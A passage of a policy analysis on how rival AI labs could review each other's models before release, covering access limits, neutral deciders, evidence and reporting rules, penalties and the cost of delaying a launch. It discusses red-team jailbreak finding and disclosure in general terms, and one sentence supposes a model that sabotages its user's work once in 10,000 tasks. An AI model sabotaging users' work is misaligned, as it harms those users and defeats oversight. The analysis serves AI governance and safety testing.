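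Too little access also hurts the developer. Evaluators who can't see how a model works or rerun their tests may overestimate what it can do, so a developer that limits a rival's access will face more false alarms raised in good faith.

Several precautions from other industries would help. With *structured access*, testers run a limited set of deeper tests through a controlled interface and never receive the model. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of everything a tester does, and document rooms on the developer's premises. These would make Musk's logs more useful, although logs can reveal that a tester copied thousands of answers but not that a tester remembers the model is very good at chemistry.

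Separating review staff from the rest of the lab would reduce some of the risk from what reviewers remember. The reviewing lab could assign people who don't build models, set prices or plan launches, and who report findings to the developer and the neutral decider before anyone in their own management. They would also have to wait, perhaps six months, before moving to a product team. These rules would make it harder for an executive to save a finding for launch week. The executive would still know that a review had begun and could guess that a launch was near, but the developer could make the date harder to guess by opening reviews well before choosing it.

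Alternatively, the rival could give its tests to a neutral body, which would run them and tell the rival only which ones the model failed. The developer wouldn't see the tests in advance, and the rival, with no direct access to the model, would learn much less about it. But this arrangement suits fixed tests better than open-ended searching, because finding a jailbreak often takes trial and error, and a tester who can't see the model's answers can't use them to adjust the next attempt. *Secure enclaves*, protected computing environments that let outsiders run tests on data they can't copy, might eventually replace the neutral body, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient on large computations.

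### Judges, witnesses or neither

The best argument for letting rivals judge is that they could start now. They understand the technology, and a panel of them wouldn't depend on Congress or the president. Musk's July plan would give them part of this role, since the labs would judge whether a developer's fix was good enough.

The number of reviewers who must agree to a delay would matter a great deal. Suppose five rivals review a model, and each has a 5% chance of calling for a baseless delay. If any one of them can impose a delay, the chance of a baseless one is 23%. If three must agree, it falls to about 0.1%. Both figures assume that the rivals act independently, which is optimistic when all five would gain from the same delay. Under a majority rule, the other labs might also overrule the one that had found a real hazard.

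The case for excluding rivals is that an independent evaluator with employee-like access sees far more than a competitor with an API account and doesn't have the same conflict of interest. Secrets would also be safer. Curi reports that some people think the labs compete too fiercely to review each other at all. Relying only on independent evaluators would be best if there were enough of them and every developer had to let them in. At present there are too few, and they work largely by invitation. The Frontier Model Forum's description of how its members use outside assessments leaves the timing and depth to the developer. Excluding rivals would also mean losing their private tests, at least until launch day, when they could buy access like anyone else.

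Rivals acting as witnesses would search for hazards and present their findings, the developer would respond, and a neutral decider would rule. An honest rival would lose very little, because a jailbreak that works will also work for the decider, while a dishonest one could no longer cause a delay simply by asking for it. However, a decider who doesn't understand the evidence may defer to whichever company sounds more confident, in effect letting that company decide. The gpt-oss review suggests that a decider with good technical assessors could avoid this, even if it couldn't run every test itself.

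The witness arrangement therefore seems the best of the three, provided that whoever hears the evidence is competent to judge it. In the US today, that probably means splitting the ruling into two steps. Evaluators with no stake in either lab would establish whether the hazard is real and how serious it is, and publish as much of their reasoning as they safely could. An official with legal authority would then decide whether the hazard justifies a delay. Politics could still affect that decision, but the official would have to overrule a public technical finding to ban a model over a trivial jailbreak or to allow the release of a dangerous one.

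## Rules that separate real hazards from delay

Even when a neutral decider makes the ruling, rivals can profit by sending it weak, late or exaggerated objections. Twelve rules could reduce that profit by making a delay less likely, shorter or less valuable, or by leaving reviewers worse off when they make a bad objection. Most of the rules would also lead reviewers to miss some real hazards or not report them.

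### Evidence that others can check

The simplest rule is that an objection must come with evidence someone else can reproduce. For a jailbreak, that means the exact prompts, the model version and how many attempts succeeded. A false claim is then much less likely to cause a delay, because whoever decides can test it. Google's Project Zero sends software makers reports of this kind, and they fixed nearly all the flaws it reported.

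*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that US agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models before choosing a response. It notes that in the Fable case, Anthropic said the claim rested only on "verbal evidence".

American government contracting offers a possible standard of proof. A company that loses a federal contract can file a *bid protest* with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). According to SmallGovCon's *GAO Report Discusses Potential Reforms for Fee Shifting and Enhanced Pleading Standards*, GAO has proposed that protesters supply evidence that would make their claim likely if nobody contradicted it. The US patent office asks for something similar from challengers. This standard would suit a reviewing lab, which can show what a model did but can't see the developer's evidence.

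This rule would miss hazards that rarely show up. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work once in 10,000 tasks, and a reviewing lab sees it once. A decider who reran the task 1,000 times would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it again. A full log of a single event should therefore be enough to start more testing, but not to stop a release by itself.

A second way to check good faith is to require the reviewing lab to run the same test on its own models and on leading models already on sale. If the lab then exaggerates a flaw that its own models share, it makes them look worse too. This comparison made Amazon's jailbreak look minor. Anthropic (2026) has asked for a similar legal requirement, under which a government agency would hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards.

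But a flaw that every model shares may still be dangerous. If each new model only has to be no worse than the last, developers could all release models with the same serious hazard. Warning every developer about a shared flaw makes more sense than delaying one company because of it.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a tool for giving that warning. It takes one report and prepares it for every developer, security body and incident database it concerns. Today, someone who wants to warn a dozen organizations might spend a day or more filling in separate forms. The tool was still a demonstration at its release in July 2026, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports. If reviewing labs had to use such a system, an objection to a competitor's model would also go to every other company with the same problem,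 including the reviewing lab if its own models had it.

### A threshold set in advance

The review also needs a written standard for how serious a hazard must be to delay a release. Rivals would then gain less from trivial objections, which might otherwise succeed when officials are nervous. The drug law allows this problem because a petition against a generic only has to raise a plausible issue.

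The most developed example is Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks. It uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Graders can raise the calculated score if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. That is sensible for safety, but it means a rival can argue for a higher score in every case.

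Who grades the reports matters as much as the scale. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that developers grade reports about their own models, often using private rubrics, and have a reason to understate the results. They want developers to publish their rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert. A developer could still overrule the expert, but its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the override would appear in published statistics.

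Many of the worst hazards have no comparable scale. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress at improving themselves. A threshold written mainly for hacking could exclude a hazard nobody anticipated. The decider should still be able to consider such a hazard, with a written explanation of why the usual scale doesn't fit.

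### Reporting a hazard promptly

A reviewing lab should have to report a serious hazard within a day or two of recognizing it. This mainly shortens the delay, because the developer can start fixing the problem while the review continues. Companies that petition against generic drugs already have to certify when they learned the facts, but they don't have to report them at that point.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on independent verification, sets such deadlines. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. LegiScan's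 *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on July 23. The bill doesn't set deadlines for rivals who review a model, but Congress could easily extend these to them.

Prompt reporting conflicts with the rule on evidence. A lab may need a week to show that a strange result wasn't caused by its own misconfigured sandbox. If its report has to be both immediate and complete, it will either send a poor one or claim to have recognized the hazard later than it did. It would be better to require a short notice within two days and the full evidence within a week. The notice alone shouldn't stop a release.

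A duty to report should also come with a duty to acknowledge reports, or a developer could later say it never saw the warning. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent Musk's AI company a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of requests, along with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He used the company's address for such reports and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies sometimes ignore reports because a written record could hurt them in a lawsuit.

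### A clock that runs out

A fixed deadline for the review limits how long a rival can delay a release. Once it passes, the developer may release the model unless the decider has ordered otherwise. Bid protests show that an office can meet such a deadline with a heavy caseload. GAO closed 1,676 protests in fiscal 2025 and issued every final decision within the 100 days the law allows (GAO, 2025).

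The proposed review periods for AI models differ widely. Musk wants a week or two. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share their models up to 30 days before release, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) leaves the length to Congress, but it would let a developer release its model without penalty if the US testing center missed the deadline. The center could recommend fixes but not block a release. Khan objects that such a requirement binds developers only if the center has enough staff to keep up, which is a serious weakness for an agency with a budget of $10 million a year.

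Developers could also use up the review period by giving reviewers a faulty login or answering questions slowly. The period should start when reviewers have working access, and pause whenever the developer withholds something it has agreed to provide.

Two weeks seems enough to find most jailbreaks. CNAS reports that Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find one that worked across many requests to GPT-5.5. With Fable 5, the institute took hours to find one that worked in single exchanges and days to extend it to long tasks with software tools. But finding out whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work could take months, because testers have to recruit people and watch them try. A developer should start those tests on an earlier version of the model, well before it sets a launch date.

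If a hazard still needs more time, the decider could extend the review once and give reasons. The FRONTIER Act would similarly limit emergency orders. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and the commerce secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. Anthropic's framework also suggests that emergency measures lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. In both cases, the hold ends unless somebody acts to continue it, so a rival can't benefit for long from an official's slowness.

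### No automatic hold

The most important rule is probably that no objection stops a release unless a neutral decider orders a hold. A false objection then causes a delay only if the decider makes a mistake, whereas every false objection would cause one if holds were automatic. Patent challenges already follow this rule, since the patent normally stays in force until the challenge is decided.

By contrast, a bid protest filed in time usually stops work under the new contract. If another company held the old contract, that incumbent keeps the work and the income in the meantime. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports a feeling in the market, "whether true or not", that some of these incumbents protest just to get the extra time.

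Fewer than 1.5% of Defense Department purchases draw a protest each year, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. This is some evidence that automatic holds don't always lead to abuse. But most losing bidders aren't incumbents, so they earn nothing from the delay, and they have to sell to the same agency again. Nearly all AI developers, however, would gain something if a rival's launch were delayed.

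GAO sustained 53 of the 380 protests it decided on the merits in 2025, or 14%. But protesters got some relief in 52% of cases, largely because agencies often change course before a ruling. Agencies don't have to explain why. Many had presumably found a real mistake, but some may have given in because that was quicker than defending a sound decision. A developer facing an automatic hold would be tempted to do the same, and might weaken its model to satisfy an unfounded objection.

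Leaving out the hold also has a drawback, because a valid objection may then be upheld too late to change the outcome. This happened in a dispute over satellite terminals, when ATP protested the Air Force's choice of a competitor, iGov. ATP had missed the five-day window for an automatic hold, so iGov kept working. In December 2024 GAO agreed with ATP that the Air Force had announced one standard and applied another. The Air Force then refused to reopen the competition because ending iGov's contract would be expensive and slow, which left ATP with little more than its legal costs.

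A correct objection to an AI model could come too late in the same way, especially if the model has open weights. The decider therefore needs the power to order a short provisional hold within a day or so. The FRONTIER Act would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk for a final order, and the commerce secretary would have to justify any order if the developer asked for a hearing. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through the act. That might have prevented the use of export controls against Fable, unless officials had cited another concern.

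### Interests, publication and track records

Whoever signs an objection should disclose the lab's investments in either company, any competing launch in the next few months, and who approved the filing. Only whoever rules on the objection needs to see the launch dates. Disclosure raises the expected penalty for lying, because it is easier to prove that a signed statement is false than to prove a bad motive. But disclosure alone isn't a strong deterrent. In 2007, Congress required a certification for drug petitions, and it had little visible effect on the share of petitions that succeeded in the following years.

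The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier's lead official to sign a statement that a report is accurate, leaves out nothing material and is free of conflicts of interest. A rival could never honestly sign the part about conflicts. The part about omissions is more useful, because it would make the reviewing lab report the tests the model passed. Few hazards should go unreported because of this rule, although a lab might keep quiet about a minor one to avoid revealing its own launch.

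Publishing objections and rulings would let outsiders rerun the tests and see which labs exaggerate. The record should also include reviews that found no problems, because otherwise nobody could spot two labs going easy on each other. OpenAI's blueprint includes part of this, since developers would publish the testing center's findings and their own responses.

Publication can also make reviewers less candid, because a tester may leave out doubts she expects to see in a newspaper. The nuclear industry kept its plant ratings secret for fear of this. But AI companies currently keep too much secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug-bounty programs for biological and chemical dangers, with confidentiality terms that stop researchers from disclosing even a fixed jailbreak without permission. The terms also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another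 affected company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited embargo, after which researchers could describe their findings without releasing the prompts or the dangerous answers. Anthropic's newer program for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking has similar rules. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. In a cross-lab review, the final objection and ruling could become public on similar terms while the testers' working notes stayed private.

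Keeping a record of each lab's accuracy gives a lab less to gain from a false objection, because the decider will take that lab's next one less seriously. But the record shouldn't be a simple count of right and wrong objections, because a lab that sees a 5% chance of disaster should say so, even though such warnings will be wrong 19 times out of 20.

Labs could instead attach a probability to each objection, and the decider could score those probabilities with the *Brier score*, which is used to grade forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the hazard proves real and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A lab that believes 5% and says 5% can expect a score of about 0.05, but if it says 60% to get attention, it can expect 0.35. Honestly reporting a small risk therefore no longer hurts the lab's record. But a lab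 may review only a handful of models a year, so its record will build up slowly.

### Penalties for baseless objections

Fines and fees make a bad objection more expensive. Congress recently introduced a small penalty for bid protests. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* explains that the Defense Department may withhold up to 5% of what an incumbent contractor earns while its protest holds up the new contract. The contractor loses that money if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking "any reasonable legal or factual basis".

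The penalty may be too small to deter much. Suppose an incumbent receives $10 million a month at a 10% profit margin (both figures assumed). A protest that lasts 100 days brings in about $33 million, of which $3.3 million is profit. The company forfeits at most $1.6 million, so it still gains at least about $1.7 million. In practice, GAO would probably dismiss a baseless protest much sooner, which would shrink both the profit and the penalty.

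GAO had opposed making losers pay, warning Congress that this could reduce competition and harm the contracting system, according to Washington Technology's *GAO pushes back on making losers pay for failed bid protests* (2025). GAO thought its existing procedures were enough to limit the harm from baseless protests, and Haynes Boone says the office had dismissed more than 10,000 protests early over ten years. Even so, in July 2026 the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing asked Congress to extend the new penalty beyond the Defense Department, PilieroMazza reports. GAO's argument seems right for AI too, because early dismissal removes what a lab would gain from a baseless objection without deterring labs that have valid ones.

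Penalties for false claims are most likely to deter reports of honest doubts. A tester who is 20% sure of a serious hazard ought to report it, but a company lawyer will see an 80% chance of a fine. The fine should therefore apply only if a lab knew its claim was false or hid evidence against it. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception for developers, who wouldn't face penalties for wrong statements in their safety reports if they made them reasonably and in good faith.

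Independent testers have started to get some protection of this kind. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules of engagement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programs, launched a standard promise for companies to adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It builds on the Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. A promise that covered rival labs would need an exception for copying, since a competitor could copy a model while testing it.

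### Random reviewers and the price of silence

Assigning reviewers at random makes it harder for labs to trade favors or retaliate against each other. Suppose six labs take part, and each model gets two reviewers drawn from the other five. A lab that wants revenge on another has only a 40% chance of reviewing that lab's next model. The chance that two particular labs will review each other's next models is 16%. Anthropic's framework suggests random assignment for professional evaluators, particularly when the stakes are high, so that companies can't choose a lenient one.

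The draw may leave out the lab that would have found the problem. If only one of the five rivals has the right test for a hazard, a random draw of two reviewers will exclude that lab 60% of the time. Labs that aren't drawn should therefore be able to send their tests to the neutral evaluators. Drawing two or more reviewers also discourages them from staying silent about a hazard, provided they report separately.

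A reviewer could also face a penalty for hazards that it missed or kept quiet about. Suppose a lab gains nothing from delay, pays *F* for a false alarm and pays *M* for staying silent about a real hazard. It will object when

chance that the hazard is real > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

With *F* at $1 million and *M* at $9 million (both assumed), the lab objects when it puts the chance of a real hazard above 10%. Raising the penalty for silence lowers that threshold and causes more false alarms. But if any objection earned the lab $5.2 million from a week's delay, it would object every time, because the gain would far exceed the fine. These penalties can work properly only after other rules have removed most of the gain from delay.

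Honest misses and concealed findings need different treatment. A lab that is penalized heavily for every hazard it misses will object to everything or refuse to review at all, so an honest miss should count only against its record. If there is evidence in the logs that its staff recognized a hazard and said nothing, the lab should lose the right to review other companies' models. Some labs might be glad to stop reviewing, so a lab that conceals a hazard should also lose something it values, such as quick reviews of its own models.

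### When a hold is worth its cost

A decider has to compare the harm that a hold might prevent with what people lose while they wait. In its simplest form, a hold is worthwhile when

*p* × *s* × *H* > *w* × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the hazard is real, *s* is the share of the harm that the hold would prevent, *H* is the harm, *w* is the length of the hold in weeks, and *C* is what each week costs the public. The cost includes the value of the model to people who would use it for defense, such as security teams fixing their software. The share *s* is a reminder that waiting alone does nothing. Someone has to use the time to fix the problem or finish a test.

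The FRONTIER Act would judge developers' precautions by a related standard, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard doesn't quite suit holds, because a model with $5 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm would pass even if a two-week hold costing $40 million could remove the danger. Whoever decides on a hold should count only the benefits that people lose during the wait.

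For catastrophic hazards, one missed case can do more harm than many needless delays. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of harm, and a two-week hold would prevent half of that harm but cost the public $20 million a week. The hold is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. Even 1,000 needless holds would cost $40 billion, less than the $50 billion of harm that a single hold would prevent when the hazard was real.

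Whether a decider should hold a model when reviewers warn of a catastrophe depends on how often those reviewers object to safe models. Suppose 1 in 10,000 models has a catastrophic hazard, and rivals object to 80% of those. If they also object to half of all safe models, an objection raises the chance of a hazard only to about 1 in 6,250, which is too low to justify a hold. If they object to just 5% of safe models, it raises the chance to about 1 in 625, which is high enough. Accurate reviewers are therefore valuable even when the decider ought to be very cautious.

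If the possible harm were $1 trillion, the threshold would fall to 1 in 12,500. A two-week wait would then be worthwhile for every model, even if nobody objected. Developers should build that wait into their schedules and use it for testing, so that a rival would gain nothing by demanding it.

These numbers are much less certain than the formula makes them look. Nobody knows what share of models could cause a disaster, and a small change in the estimate can reverse the answer. The calculation is still useful because whoever makes the decision has to state their assumptions, which a developer or a rival can then challenge.

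### One objection under two designs

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on day 14 of a review. On day 2, a rival lab finds that a jailbreak gets the model to take over machines in a simulated hospital network. There is a 30% chance that the hazard is real and serious. Otherwise, the lab set up the test incorrectly. Every figure in this example is an assumption.

In the first design, any rival can veto a release. The reviewing lab has no duty to report a hazard early, so it waits until day 13. If the hazard is real, the developer needs 14 days to fix it and another seven to satisfy the lab. If it isn't, the developer needs the same 21 days to persuade a competitor that is in no hurry, so the model comes out on day 34 in both cases.

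The alternative is a 14-day review with a neutral decider. The lab must report within two days, so the developer hears about the jailbreak on day 4 and starts working on a fix in case the objection is upheld. Neutral evaluators rerun the test, and the decider rules on day 10. The decider upholds 90% of objections about real hazards and 5% of mistaken ones. If it upholds this one, the developer finishes the fix on day 18, the evaluators check it for two days, and the model comes out on day 20. Otherwise, the model comes out on time.

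| All figures assumed | Any rival can veto | 14-day review, neutral decider |
|---|---|---|
| Day the lab reports | 13 | 4 |
| Average delay if the hazard is real | 20 days | 5.4 days |
| Average delay if it isn't | 20 days | 0.3 days |
| Lab's net gain if the hazard is real | $14.4 million | $3.5 million |
| Lab's net gain if it isn't | $14.4 million | –$0.3 million |
| Chance of release with an unfixed hazard | 0% | 3% |

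The lab's gains are calculated from the earlier figures of $5.2 million a week and $0.5 million for testing and writing up the objection. A mistaken or dishonest objection earns the lab as much as a true one under the veto, but only a true objection is profitable with the neutral decider.

The veto catches every real hazard that a rival reports. The neutral decider misses 10% of them, which produces the 3%. If the hazard would do $1 billion of harm, those misses cost $30 million on average. Delay costs the public another $5 million, so the total is $35 million, compared with $57 million under the veto. But if the hazard would do more than about $1.7 billion of harm, the veto is cheaper.

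A decider can avoid most of that problem by being more cautious when the stakes are higher. Suppose it upholds 99% of objections about real hazards and half of the mistaken ones. For a $10 billion hazard, the total cost is then about $41 million, which is less than under the veto because even an unnecessary hold lasts only six days. But a false objection now earns the lab that makes it about $1.7 million after costs, so a cautious decider needs the track records and penalties more than a strict one does.

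This example also assumes that the neutral decider can finish its test in six days. If the test took until day 40, the decider would have to rule on day 10 without a result. It could let the developer release the model on time, on day 14, or hold it for 26 more days, which would cost the public about $74 million. Holding the model would be worthwhile for a $1 billion hazard if the chance that the hazard was real were above 7.4%, assuming the test would catch it and the developer could then fix it at once. The decider should clearly wait if that chance is 30%, but if it is 5%, the decider should allow release on day 14, perhaps only to customers the developer knows, and keep testing.
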